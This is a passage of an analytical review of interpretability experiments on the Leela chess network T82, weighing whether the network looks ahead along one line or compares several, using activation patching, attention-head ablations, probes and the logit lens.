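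Sandmann and colleagues later tested these four heads on forgotten puzzles, whose solution ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. L12H17 and L13H3 behaved much like L12H12, and the two heads in layer 11 had no visible effect. The researchers then took puzzles in which patching indicated look-ahead and the solution still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the connection from the 3rd move to the 1st in L12H12 removed the solution from first place at that layer in 29.9% of these puzzles. Cutting it in L13H3 as well raised the figure to 44.4%. When they instead cut the most heavily weighted other connection in each head, the figure was 7.5%. L13H3 can partly make up for the loss of L12H12, so an experiment that disables one head at a time will underestimate how much the network depends on this information.

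### The opponent's moves

Patching the 2nd move's target square had little effect in the earlier experiments, and Cruz found no significant direct effect for the 4th move either, unless another move in the line landed on the same square. Yet Cruz's probes, trained on 12345-type puzzles, in which every move by either side lands on a different square, located both the player's and the opponent's moves with high accuracy.

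Some of the probes' success on the 2nd move may not reflect anything T82 learned. Probes trained on the random network were also notably better at the first two moves than at later ones, perhaps because a probe can predict many of these moves from the positions of the pieces alone.

One of the two explanations Jenner and colleagues gave for the weak effect of the 2nd move is that the reply is too obvious to need much computation. This is less convincing for longer lines, because their filter, which selected puzzles with obvious replies, never covered the 4th move, and Cruz dropped it for the seven-move puzzles. Many of the replies may still be forced, though, because these are tactical puzzles.

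The other was that the measurement may be unable to detect the reply, and the altered boards may make this worse. An alteration that spoils the player's follow-up can leave the reply unchanged. In the knight sacrifice, Black can take the knight on g6 whether or not there is an extra pawn on h6. If the reply in such a puzzle had its own square, the network might represent the same reply there on both boards, so patching that square would change little even if the network relied on it.

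The network may also use information about the opponent indirectly, as Cruz suggests, without storing it on the square where the opponent's reply lands. Lin and colleagues found an example in the newer network BT4, where the squares an enemy rook defends affect the score of a queen move. A network could account for such defences without representing any particular reply.

T82 might calculate a variation as a chess player does, working out a move, the opponent's best answer and a follow-up that suits that answer. Or it might represent where its own pieces will go and a general estimate of whether the opponent can interfere. The 3rd move's square would be important in both cases, but only in the first would the choice depend on a specific reply.

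One of the probing results fits the second possibility somewhat better. In 12345 puzzles, the opponent's 4th move is harder to read than the player's 5th, although the 5th comes later and should depend on it. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network represents the opponent's moves less directly or with less certainty. The result would also make sense if the same 5th move works against several defences, since the network could then choose it without predicting the defence.

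A more direct test would use altered boards on which the sacrifice fails because the opponent has a different, better reply. The experimenter would then patch only the squares involved in that reply. If this made the sacrifice less likely, and patching comparable squares did not have the same effect, that would be good evidence that the network's choice depends on its prediction of the opponent's reply.

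## Could these experiments have detected a second line?

The 2024 experiments found one continuation per puzzle, but they don't show that T82 follows only one. A network that also worked out the continuations of the moves it rejects would have produced much the same results, because the puzzles, the altered boards, the way of measuring effects and the probe could each have kept the experiments from detecting a second line. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they studied look-ahead along a single line and did not test whether Leela compares several.

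The invented position from the first section shows how these experiments could miss a second line. White can sacrifice the queen on g8 and then mate with the knight on f7, or trade queens on c5 and then retreat the knight to g4. Suppose the policy gives the sacrifice 60%, the trade 30% and all other moves 10%. A one-line network represents only what follows the sacrifice, while a two-line network also represents the retreat to g4.

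### Puzzles with one good answer

Lichess selects positions in which only one move keeps the player's advantage. The other moves are much worse, although Sandmann and colleagues note that these moves don't necessarily lose. A two-line network might follow the queen trade, find the worse endgame and give the trade a low probability. A one-line network might produce the same output by using a rule of thumb.

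The requirement that T82 give at least 50% to each of the player's moves excludes positions where two moves have nearly equal probabilities. If T82 gave the sacrifice 45% and the trade 40%, the example would be excluded. At 60% and 30% it would stay in, but none of the experiments examines how the network arrives at the 30%. The requirement also removes the puzzles that T82 gets wrong. In those puzzles, the annotated solution is a line that T82 rejected, so the team would have had labels for a rejected line.

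The team had good reasons to filter so strictly. In a post about the work, Jenner recalled that early results on ordinary tactics puzzles were noisy and often small, and became cleaner once the team dropped puzzles a weak network could solve. Jenner added that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in "normal" ones. Normal positions often offer several reasonable moves, so comparing lines might be most useful there, but the dataset leaves them out.

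### What patching a rejected line would do

Patching detects only what differs between the two boards. The altered boards had to spoil the best move but didn't have to affect any other line. In the example, removing the pawn on h7 ruins the mate but doesn't change the queen trade. A network that looked ahead along both lines would represent the same retreat to g4 on both boards, so patching g4 would change very little.

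Some alterations would disturb the trade as well, but the experiments would still be unlikely to reveal it. Suppose patching g4 lowers the trade's score by 1, which multiplies its weight in the softmax by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The trade's 0.30 becomes 0.11, and the probability of the sacrifice rises:

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.11 + 0.10) ≈ 0.74

The log odds of the sacrifice go up from 0.41 to 1.05. Jenner and colleagues measured reductions in log odds, so this would count as a reduction of −0.64. For the other squares, they averaged only the largest reduction in each puzzle, which would almost never come from a square whose patching raises the log odds of the preferred move. The low average is therefore not evidence against a second line.

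The test of L12H12 could also have missed a second line. In the two-line network, this head might carry information from f7 to g8 for the sacrifice and from g4 to c5 for the trade. An attention head divides its weights separately for each receiving square, so a large weight into g8 does not prevent an equally large one into c5. The connection from g4 to c5 would be among the 4,095 the researchers zeroed together as a control. Losing it could raise or lower the sacrifice's log odds, depending on whether the information counted for or against the trade. One would expect a small combined effect with or without a second route.

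### What the probe was trained to find

All the probe's training examples come from the principal variation, so in this position it would learn to predict f7, the 3rd move's target square, when given g8, the 1st move's. A two-line network's activations might link c5 with g4 just as strongly, but the probe is never given c5, so it would still predict f7 and be scored as correct. Its 92% accuracy measures how reliably it can find the annotated follow-up, not how many other follow-ups the network represents. The probe's softmax also makes the probabilities of the 64 squares sum to one, so if f7 gets a high probability, g4 must get a low one.

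An easy check would be to give the trained probe c5 and see whether it predicts g4. If it didn't, the result would be hard to interpret, because the probe was trained only on winning moves and may depend on features that mark the preferred line. A correct prediction would need a baseline, since a probe might predict a knight's retreat from the position of the pieces alone. A better test would be to train a new probe on the continuations of rejected moves, which Lichess doesn't provide but a chess engine could.

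The team originally planned to probe for future board positions. Looking back, Jenner asked what such a probe should look for when several futures are plausible. The network might represent only the likeliest position, the probability of each position, or a separate future for each move it could play now. A network that looks ahead along two lines would do the last of these. The published probe could in principle read these separate futures, because its output depends on the first move it is given, but the experiment gave it only one first move per puzzle.

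### Several replies to the same move

The filters also remove most branching at the opponent's reply. A chess player considering a sacrifice has to check every good defence, because the sacrifice works only if there is an answer to each. The filters keep a position only if the weak network gives the annotated reply a probability of at least 50%, or 70% according to Cruz, who describes the same dataset. At either threshold, a second reply can still have some probability, but only the annotated one is labelled.

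In the example, Black's only legal reply to the queen sacrifice is to capture with the rook. A network that can prepare for several defences and one that can prepare only for the most likely one would therefore both represent only the knight's jump to f7. Jenner mentions an attention head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but the team did not study it in enough detail to include it in the paper. Cruz's seven-move puzzles had no filter on replies, but their labels came only from the principal variation. Neither set of experiments tests whether T82 prepares for more than one defence.

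Some puzzles do branch at the player's follow-up, because Lichess allows several mating moves at the end of a puzzle. Cruz found ten in which the 1st and 2nd moves are the same but two different 3rd moves give mate. In the puzzle where head L12H12 was most active, both mating squares supported the 1st move through that head, though the head's contribution was fairly small.

Patching can miss such cases. If either of two components is enough to produce an output, corrupting only one barely changes that output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this an OR gate and warn that corrupting one component at a time will miss both. Jenner and colleagues patched one square at a time, so they could have missed a future move if another was enough to produce the same output.

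### Two routes to mate

Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but has also described how it might choose a move without doing so. The network could work out a single promising line and, if that line fails, fall back on a "safe" move chosen by a rule of thumb. In the example, it would examine the sacrifice and, if the h7 pawn is missing, play the queen trade without working out what comes next. Jenner would call this look-ahead but arguably not search. Patching f7 would make this network abandon the sacrifice, just as it would a network that had worked out both lines.

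In the December 2024 interview with Filan, Jenner described an informal test on a few positions in which two different first moves each begin a mating sequence. When the researchers intervened on one of the moves, the network's evaluation stayed high. When they intervened on both, the network no longer evaluated the position as winning, and the effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects. Jenner saw this as a sign of "some kind of logical 'or' or maximum structure", in which either mate is enough. If the network used the fallback strategy, disturbing the single line it follows should lower the evaluation, even if another mate is available. If the result held up, it would be evidence that the network takes both mates into account.

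The team tried this only once and did not publish it. The main obstacle was finding enough suitable positions automatically. Cruz later searched the full Lichess database for positions where T82's top two moves both force mate in two and the opponent's reply captures the piece that just moved. Cruz found none and had to construct some by hand.

The result is also ambiguous because, when the probability of winning is close to 100%, even a large drop in the log odds lowers it relatively little. Suppose the log odds start at 6 and disturbing each mate lowers them by 4, so they fall to 2 when one mate is disturbed and to −2 when both are. The table compares this with a network in which the log odds stay at 6 as long as one mate is undisturbed.

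| Mates disturbed | Log odds if the evidence adds up | Probability of winning | Log odds if either mate suffices | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 99.8% | 6 | 99.8% |
| One | 2 | 88% | 6 | 99.8% |
| Both | −2 | 12% | −2 | 12% |

In the additive case, the first disturbance lowers the evaluation by about 12 percentage points and the second lowers it by about 76, although both remove the same amount of evidence. The evaluation stays high after the first and collapses after the second, much as Jenner described. A network could behave like this without following either mate to its end, for instance by adding up signs that the king is in danger. Jenner gave no figures in the interview and did not say which scale the team used. The paper's experiments on the value head used log odds, which would avoid this problem.

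The same difficulty arises in other fields. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper, points out that two factors can have purely additive effects on one scale and appear to interact on another. For the two mates, one can check this by measuring the reduction in log odds from each disturbance alone, D₁ and D₂, and from both together, D₁₂, and then calculating

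I = D₁₂ − D₁ − D₂

In the additive case, I is 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. If either mate suffices, I is 8 − 0 − 0 = 8.

Another check is to run the patching in reverse, starting with both mates disturbed and restoring one. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, recommend combining the two directions to tell OR gates from components whose effects add up. Disturbing or restoring one additive component changes the output, whereas one input to an OR gate changes it only when restored. They caution that additive components can be mistaken for OR gates if the two tests are not equally sensitive. Measuring the effects as probabilities could lead to this mistake here. Restoring one mate in the additive case raises the probability of winning from 12% to 88%, which looks like an almost complete recovery but restores only half of the lost log odds.

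Even a clear OR gate might not mean that the network represents two separate lines. Jenner said that the two sequences in these positions end up very similar, so the network might represent one mate that two different moves can start. The test also measured the network's evaluation, not its choice of move.

Filan had proposed a test of that choice. Suppose the network can reach mate by a knight route or a rook route, and it prefers the knight. The experimenter would disturb its representation of the later knight mate and see whether it plays the rook move instead. The result would not depend on whether one measures probabilities or log odds, because both rank the moves in the same order. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics paper, makes the related point that an interaction that reverses the direction of an effect remains on any scale that preserves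 order.

But a switch to the rook move would not be enough to show that the network had represented the rook's mate, because any probability the knight move loses goes to other moves. If the knight move starts at 60%, the rook move at 30% and everything else at 10%, lowering the knight move's score by 3 puts the rook move at about 70%, even if the network has never represented the rook's mate. The experimenter would also have to disturb the network's representation of that later mate and see whether the rook move loses its lead. If it did, and equally large disturbances elsewhere did not have the same effect, the network's second choice would also depend on what comes after it.

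## Does the network represent the continuation of a second candidate move?

Cruz looked directly for a second line in positions where T82 has no clear preference between two first moves. When Cruz disturbed the square where the 3rd move of the second choice's line would land, T82 often became more likely to play its first choice. Cruz concludes that the network considers several move sequences. This is the most direct evidence so far that T82 looks ahead along more than one line. It doesn't show that the network compares the lines, because the same result would appear if each move's score depended only on its own continuation.

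### From four million puzzles to 609

Cruz searched all 4,062,423 puzzles then in the Lichess database for those with a three-move principal variation and two first moves to which T82 assigned roughly equal probabilities. Ideally, each move would have a probability of 50%, but Cruz accepted any position in which both had at least 30%.

Lichess annotates the continuation of only one of these moves. Cruz takes the other from T82's policy. After each of the two first moves, T82 must assign at least 70% probability to one reply, and then at least 70% to one follow-up. Each candidate therefore has a single line that T82's policy favors. This gets around the lack of labels that kept Jenner and colleagues from studying the lines T82 rejects.

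One of the two lines must be the puzzle's principal variation, or T82 would not be close to solving the puzzle. Only one first move in a Lichess puzzle keeps the player's advantage, although Cruz describes the two as about equally good. T82 is therefore usually giving similar probabilities to the right move and a mistake.

Cruz calls the two lines A and B, where A is the line with the more probable first move. A is therefore the favoured line and B the rejected line, though the margin is sometimes small, and either can be the principal variation. The squares where A's 1st and 3rd moves land are called 1A and 3A, and the corresponding squares for B are 1B and 3B.

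These four squares must all be different so that patching can distinguish them. This also excludes pairs of lines in which the player makes the same two moves in the opposite order. The opponent's replies must not land on 3A or 3B, so that an effect there can't come from the 2nd move. As before, the puzzle has to be hard for the weak network, and the opponent's reply has to be easy for it.

Cruz also dropped every puzzle whose principal variation ends in mate, because T82 seems to behave differently when a mate in two is available, even if it rates another move higher. The dataset therefore has little in common with the positions in the informal two-mates test that Jenner described to Filan.

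In the earlier experiments, the altered boards could leave a second line intact. Cruz's last condition was that each alteration make T82 much less likely to choose either first move while keeping both legal. Patching 3B then inserts activations from a board on which B no longer works.

The selected pairs may be more closely related than two typical candidate moves, because one small change, such as adding a pawn, has to spoil both lines. This is most likely when the lines rely on the same feature of the position or when both fail to meet the same new threat.

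After all these filters, 609 puzzles remained, or about one in 6,700.

### What patching the second line did

Cruz plotted results for four groups of puzzles, sorted by where the pieces land. The groups contain 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, for a total of 267 of the 609. Each group has a six-digit label that gives the landing squares of three moves in line A, then three in line B. The group of 71 is labelled 123425, so A's moves land on squares 1, 2 and 3, and B's on 4, 2 and 5. The opponent's reply lands on the same square in both lines, while the player's four moves land on four other squares.

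In all four groups, patching 1B strongly raised the odds of A's first move, and patching 1A did the same for B's. Patching 3B often raised the odds of A's first move, and patching 3A often raised the odds of B's. Patching 1B and 3B had the largest effects in the groups where the attention head L12H12 is also important.

Cruz takes the result for 1B as a sign that T82 can weigh immediate alternatives, and the result for 3B as a sign that it considers their longer-term consequences. The 1B result doesn't require look-ahead. The policy head scores B's first move partly from 1B, so inserting activations from a board where the move is bad should lower that score even in a network that only reacts to surface features.

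The result for 3B is more interesting because the policy head doesn't normally use that square to score either first move. Patching 3B can change the choice between A and B only if information from that square reaches other squares in a layer before the policy head.

### How A can rise without a comparison

Weakening B makes A more probable, because the probabilities must add up to one. Suppose A and B each start at 45% and all other moves together have 10%. A patch lowers B's raw score by 1 and leaves every other score unchanged. B's weight in the softmax shrinks by a factor of e⁻¹, from 0.45 to about 0.166, and the probability of A becomes

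0.45 / (0.45 + 0.166 + 0.10) ≈ 0.63

A's log odds rise by 0.73, from −0.20 to 0.53, although A's own score is unchanged. This rise doesn't require any component inside the network to detect that B has become worse and promote A in response.

More generally, let p_B be B's initial probability and r the combined probability of the other moves. Lowering B's score by d raises A's log odds by

ln[(p_B + r) / (p_B · e^(−d) + r)]

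The size of this effect depends on B's starting probability. The table shows the rise when B's score falls by 1 and the other moves start at 10%.

| A | B | Rise in A's log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45% | 0.73 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.64 |
| 85% | 5% | 0.24 |
| 89% | 1% | 0.06 |

B's own log odds fall by exactly 1 in every row. Near-ties are useful for detecting a second line because a disturbance to B will be clearly visible in A's odds. But the softmax alone can produce a large effect there, which makes near-ties poorly suited to comparison.

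Cruz found a smaller range of effects than in the single-line experiments and attributes this largely to the network dividing its odds between two branches. This explanation is only partly right, because the split shrinks the effect only when a patch lowers both candidates' scores. If moves A and B each start at 45% and both scores fall by 1, A's log odds fall by only 0.27, because its main rival has weakened too. If only A's score falls by 1, its log odds fall by 1, just as they would if it had started at 90%. The patches could well lower both scores here, since every altered board spoils both lines. The lack of mating lines may also contribute, because L12H12 matters most in lines that end in mate.

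### What the 3rd-move effect still shows

The softmax can explain why A rises when B falls, but not why B falls. If patching 3B lowers B's score, that score depends on information stored where B's follow-up would land. Jenner and colleagues found the same kind of dependence for the move T82 prefers, and Cruz's result would extend that finding to a close second choice.

It also makes general damage an unlikely explanation. A patch that harmed both candidates about equally would usually lower the log odds of both, as in the example above. Patching 3B often raises the log odds of A, so the disturbance must be at least somewhat specific to B or to some other rival of A.

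That other rival could be a third move, since Cruz's filters don't exclude positions in which a piece can already move to 3B on the 1st move. Patching the square might then weaken that immediate move and shift some of its probability to A. With A and B at 45% each, removing all the other moves would raise A's log odds by only 0.20, but Cruz's limits allow the other moves to have up to 40%, so the effect could be larger. B's odds would help distinguish the two explanations, since they should rise along with A's if patching weakens a third move, but fall if it disturbs B's continuation.

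A harder problem is that the plotted results are averages over many puzzles. Suppose T82 follows only line A in half of the puzzles and only line B in the other half, and scores the other move by a rule of thumb. Patching 3A lowers A's score by 1 in the first half and has no effect in the second, while patching 3B lowers B's score by 1 in the second half and has no effect in the first. Each patch then has an average effect of 0.5. The averages would be the same if the network followed both lines in every puzzle and each patch had an effect of 0.5.

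A network looks ahead along several lines only if it follows them in the same forward pass. The uncertainty bands in Cruz's plots can't show whether T82 does this, because they show how precisely the experiment measured the average effect, not how the effects vary across puzzles. One could check by comparing the effects of 3A and 3B in each puzzle. If T82 follows both lines, many individual puzzles should show a clear effect for both squares. If it follows only one line in each puzzle, puzzles with a large effect for one square should show little or none for the other.

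### Measuring each move's own score

A move's log probability can rise because its own score rises or because other moves' scores fall, and the log probability alone doesn't distinguish between the two. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that, in networks generally, these changes may involve different mechanisms.

The remedy is to record the raw score of each move before the softmax. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) already measures its ablations this way in an eight-layer chess network, on the grounds that a move's raw score has a meaning independent of the alternatives. For Cruz's experiment, this would not require any new interventions, because T82 computes the raw scores on the way to its probabilities. Each explanation predicts a different pattern when the experimenter patches 3B:

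| Explanation | B's score | A's score |
|---|---|---|
| B depends on its own continuation, and the softmax does the rest | Falls | Unchanged |
| The network also promotes A when B's continuation fails | Falls | Rises |
| The patch weakens a third move that lands on 3B | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The patch damages the network in general | Falls | Falls |

Raw scores have a weakness too. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, their zero point is arbitrary, because adding 1 to every move's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If A's score rose by 0.5 and so did the scores of 30 irrelevant moves, that would not be a sign of comparison. The experimenter should therefore measure A and B against the average score of the other legal moves. Subtracting B's score from A's also avoids the arbitrary zero point, and Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust such differences most, but it would not be enough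 here because the difference grows by 1 whether A gains a point or B loses one.

An example from Lin and colleagues shows how much the distinction can matter. They studied a position in which BT4 divides most of its probability among three moves, one of which gives immediate mate. Then they removed a single feature, a recurring pattern in the network's activations, that marks the player's own pawn on g2. The scores and probabilities changed as follows:

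| Move | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 2.04 | 3.53 | 28.8% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 2.26 | −0.79 | 35.8% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 | −2.24 | 26.1% | 0.28% |

The log odds of the mating move rose by about 3.17. An increase in its own score accounts for 1.49 of this, and the remaining 1.68, more than half, comes from lower scores for other moves. The intervention didn't target a future move, so the example isn't direct evidence about look-ahead, but it shows that a large rise in one move's score can coincide with a large fall in the scores of its rivals.

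If the raw scores in Cruz's puzzles followed the first pattern, T82 would be working out the two lines separately, and only the softmax would combine them. That could still be a minimal comparison if the information on 3B concerns how well B turns out. The second pattern would be evidence for something closer to search, in which the outcome of one line affects how the network scores the other.

### One attention head, two lines

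Cruz also zeroed individual attention weights in L12H12 on the two-branch puzzles. When, in both lines, the opponent captures the piece that just moved (the AAC pattern), the head carries information from 3A to 1A and from 3B to 1B. Cruz found no significant exchange between the branches (from 3B to 1A or from 3A to 1B) and concludes that the head handles each branch independently.

This fits the first pattern in the table of explanations, where A becomes more probable only because B's score drops. If information about B's follow-up doesn't reach A's landing square, it can't directly change A's score there. But information about B could still pass from 1B to 1A through the other 23 heads in L12H12's layer or through the two layers after it. The ablation results are also changes in log odds, so A's rise after the connection within B is cut could again be due only to a drop in B's score.

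L12H12 behaves differently in the positions with two mates that Cruz built by hand. In the first, T82 chose neither mate, and the head still attended mainly to the squares of the two mating lines, but only weakly. Cruz then changed the position to discourage the rook moves that had competed with the mates. T82 now preferred the mating moves, and the head attended to the same squares much more strongly.

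In these positions, L12H12 connects the 3rd-move square of each line with its 1st-move square (g8 with f7, and c8 with d7). It makes both connections in one forward pass, so the objection about averages doesn't apply. This is some of the clearest evidence that a component of T82 can handle two continuations at once, though it comes from a few artificial positions in which both lines win.

The head also attends across the lines, from the 3rd-move square of one to the 1st-move square of the other. Cruz suggests that this reflects a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines. It could also mean that the head doesn't distinguish between the lines. If it connects squares where a piece could give mate to squares where the player could sacrifice a piece, then with two of each on the board it would connect all four pairs, including the two whose squares come from different lines. Cruz notes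 that such positions may be so rare that T82's training data included none, which makes this explanation more plausible.

An experimenter could test this by spoiling only the mate on c8 and measuring the raw score of the move to f7, which leads to the other mate. If the head mixes up the lines, that score should fall, because a mate the move doesn't lead to had been raising it. If the cross-connections compare the lines, the score should rise, because the alternative has become worse.

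L12H12 also tends to follow the principal variation when T82 prefers a different first move, if the principal variation fits the AAC pattern. Cruz noticed this in puzzles where the principal variation ended in mate. T82 ranked another move first, but the head still attended mainly to the squares of the mating line. So the head does not only follow the continuation of T82's top-ranked move.

That alone doesn't show that the network represents a second line. L12H12 might carry information only about the most striking tactic in the position, whether or not T82 plays it. The network would then represent one line, a rejected one, and might choose its move by a rule of thumb. To rule this out, one would have to find that the network also represents the continuation of its preferred move in the same position, as Cruz did in the hand-made double mates.

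### Small groups and close choices

The samples are small for the number of conditions. Elsewhere in the paper, Cruz analysed only groups with at least 50 puzzles, but two of the four groups here have 36 and 49. The effect of 3B also varies between groups, which Cruz takes to mean that the network's use of alternative lines depends on the type of position. With so few puzzles in each group, some of that variation could be due to chance.

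The puzzles were also meant to have two first moves with similar probabilities, but in about half to two-thirds of them the probabilities differ noticeably. Cruz suggests that this may explain some of the weak effects. The arithmetic offers only modest support for this explanation. With the other moves totaling 10%, changing the split from 45% each to 60% and 30% reduces the indirect effect on A from 0.73 to 0.64.

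The 30% minimum matters more for the overall question, because it limits the dataset to second moves that T82 came fairly close to playing. A network with only 15 layers might follow two lines when the choice is close and otherwise use its capacity on the move it clearly prefers. Cruz's results are equally compatible with this and with a network that works out continuations for many moves and gives most of those moves a low probability.

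Repeating the experiment with less attractive moves would require a different measurement, such as B's raw score. When B starts at 1%, lowering its raw score by 1 raises A's log odds by only 0.06, so an effect on A would be easy to miss even if T82 had worked out B's whole continuation. The forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected include moves that T82 rejects more firmly, but the rejected move is always the correct one. Neither dataset covers bad moves that T82 clearly rejects and that a chess player would have to look ahead to fault, such as a sacrifice that fails to a single defence.

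## Does the network still represent a line it ends up rejecting?

Cruz studied pairs of moves that T82 rated almost equally. Sandmann and colleagues studied "forgotten" puzzles, in which the solution ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They repeated the tests that Jenner and colleagues had run on solved puzzles, applied them to the line T82 had rejected, and found much the same pattern. This is the most direct evidence that T82 represents the continuation of a move it doesn't play. However, they did not test the continuation of the move it does play, so T82 may still follow only one line.

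The August 2025 version of the paper mainly examined whether T82 refines its choice smoothly from layer to layer, and presented the lost solutions as a sign that it doesn't. The results below come from the November 2026 revision, which examines why T82 loses those solutions.

### Reading a move from every layer

To read T82's preferred move after each layer, the researchers used the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. In many transformers it is enough to apply the network's output stage to an earlier layer's activations, because each layer adds its output to a running total and the network rescales that total only once, at the end. T82 rescales it after every addition. Within a layer, the activations h on a square change in two steps:

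h′ = Norm(α·h + attention(h))

h″ = Norm(α·h′ + feedforward(h′))

Norm gives the square's 768 numbers a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiplies each by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. The number α is fixed at about 2.34. T82's layers are numbered 0 to 14, so activations taken after layer 8 have not gone through the rescaling in layers 9 to 14. The policy head is not built to take them as input in that form.

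Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the attention and feed-forward outputs of the later layers to zero but keep the normalisation, so each remaining step reduces to Norm(α·h). This rescales the activations as usual without adding new information, and the policy head then converts the activations for all 64 squares into move probabilities. The researchers also leave out the constants that Norm adds in these layers. Keeping the constants changes the share of puzzles solved at any layer by at most 2.7 percentage points.

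Some versions of the lens train a small decoder for each layer to reproduce the final output. That would not suit this study, because the training would penalise the disagreements with the final output that the researchers wanted to find.

A network with its last layers silenced is artificial, so the researchers checked whether its moves make sense by having the policies from different layers play each other. The policy read after layer 0 reached 609 Elo, layer 10 reached 1082, layer 13 reached 1670 and the full network 2268. The intermediate policies are clearly not noise, but most of them are weak players, which can choose the right move for a poor reason. Early layers favour captures, and 78.0% of the solutions in the forgotten puzzles are captures, so a winning capture can rank first before T82 has looked ahead at all.

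### Solutions that the last layers drop

The researchers collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles using the same kind of filters as the 2024 study, except that T82 had to get the first move wrong. It still had to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the correct moves before it were on the board, so T82 would finish these combinations if someone else started them. Several other Leela networks also lose solutions on the way to the output.

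In one of the puzzles, Black can take on f1 with the queen, giving check, and force mate in two. T82 instead retreats the queen to c8, which loses. The logit lens shows how late the change comes:

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (forces mate) | 45.7% | 59.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
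| Queen to d7 | 0.01% | 0.30% | 0.31% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution still ranks first after the final layer's attention heads and loses that place only in the last step, the final feed-forward network. One layer earlier, the solution ranks first in about 44% of these puzzles, so the final layer's attention moves more solutions into first place than out of it.

The feed-forward network processes each square separately, so it can't fetch information about a rival line from elsewhere on the board. The information that makes it demote the solution must already be present on the squares it is processing. That information could be the result of an earlier comparison between lines, or just a sign that the move is risky.

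### The look-ahead tests on the rejected line

For activation patching, the researchers required the altered board to lower the solution's log odds by at least 1, instead of using the usual limit of 10%, because many forgotten solutions start near or below that limit. After they removed puzzles in which the squares to be compared overlapped, 5,597 remained.

The results resemble those for solved puzzles. In the middle and late layers, patching the square where the 3rd move lands has an unusually large effect, which fades as the 1st move's square becomes more important. The published averages slightly overstate this effect because they take the largest effect among the squares of the 3rd move and all later moves. A stricter measure uses only the 3rd move's square. In 85.9% of the puzzles, patching that square does more harm than 95% of patches to random squares, compared with the 5% of puzzles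 expected if it were no more important than a random one.

Ablating L12H12 gives a similar result. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, zeroing the one weight that carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square has a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In more than 10% of them, zeroing that one weight lowers the log odds of the solution by more than 1.5.

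In the queen puzzle, this one weight accounts for most of the mating move's remaining probability. Zeroing it lowers the move's log odds by 1.79, which reduces the probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. So even though T82 gives the move a low probability, its score still depends on where the next move would land. The remaining 1.0% is several times the 0.18% that T82 gives a pointless queen sacrifice on h2, so other connections or simpler features must also support the solution.

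On average, the effects are somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to the solution's lower starting probability, which leaves less room for its log odds to fall. Log odds have no lower limit, but the explanation is reasonable because, in the published examples, T82's final output seldom gives any legal move much less than 0.2%. The median probability of the solution is 79.5% in solved puzzles and 15.9% in forgotten ones. A fall from the median to 0.2% lowers the log odds by 7.6 in solved puzzles but only 4.5 in forgotten ones.

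In forgotten puzzles, the probes locate the 3rd move's target square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The researchers gave each probe the square of the correct 1st move rather than the move T82 chose, so the probes were decoding the continuation of a move T82 had rejected. Probes on a network with random weights also do worse on forgotten puzzles, which suggests that these continuations are harder to guess from the position of the pieces. There were also fewer forgotten puzzles to train on, roughly 6,000 instead of 16,500, which may account for some of the gap.

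Together, the tests show that T82 represents the rejected continuation and that its score for the rejected move depends on that continuation. They don't show that look-ahead is what first put the move in first place. Cutting the connections in both L12H12 and L13H3 helps test this, but the earlier figure of 44.4% covers only puzzles in which patching indicated look-ahead. Among all 3,781 forgotten puzzles whose solution ranks first at layer 13, the same cut removes the solution from first place in 32.2%, compared with 8.4% for the control. The control figure is fairly high because many of these solutions lead only narrowly. Information can also travel by other routes, so 32.2% probably underestimates how often look-ahead puts the solution first. In some of the remaining puzzles, though, the solution may lead for reasons unrelated to the moves that follow it.

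### A shift towards safe play

Sandmann and colleagues noticed that the solutions to forgotten puzzles tend to look dangerous, which may explain why T82 plays something else even if it has the continuation. In 87.3% of these puzzles, the player falls behind the starting material balance at some point in the winning line, which they count as a sacrifice. T82 replaces the solution with a quiet move in 68.3% of cases.

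The filters partly explain the 87.3% figure, since they also leave mostly sacrifices among the solved puzzles. The standard set of 10,000 puzzles, which the researchers did not filter this way, gives a fairer comparison. In that set, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones.

To see whether caution grows from layer to layer, they borrowed the hand-written evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016. Each term c gives a position a number for something a chess player would recognise, such as king safety. If a move m leads from position s to position s′, it changes the term by Δc(m) = c(s′) − c(s). The preference of layer ℓ is the average change, weighted by the probabilities π that the logit lens reads from that layer:

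Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · Δc(m)

In 10,000 positions from computer chess games, T82's early and middle layers tend to favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Its late layers increasingly favour moves that protect its own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

The timing fits, but it doesn't show that the shift causes the forgetting. The researchers tested this by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations to push the network's behaviour in a chosen direction. For each term, they calculated which change in the activations would most increase the final policy's preference for it, and averaged the answer over positions from ordinary games. This gives one direction v of 768 numbers, which they add to all 64 squares:

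h_steered = h + k · M · v

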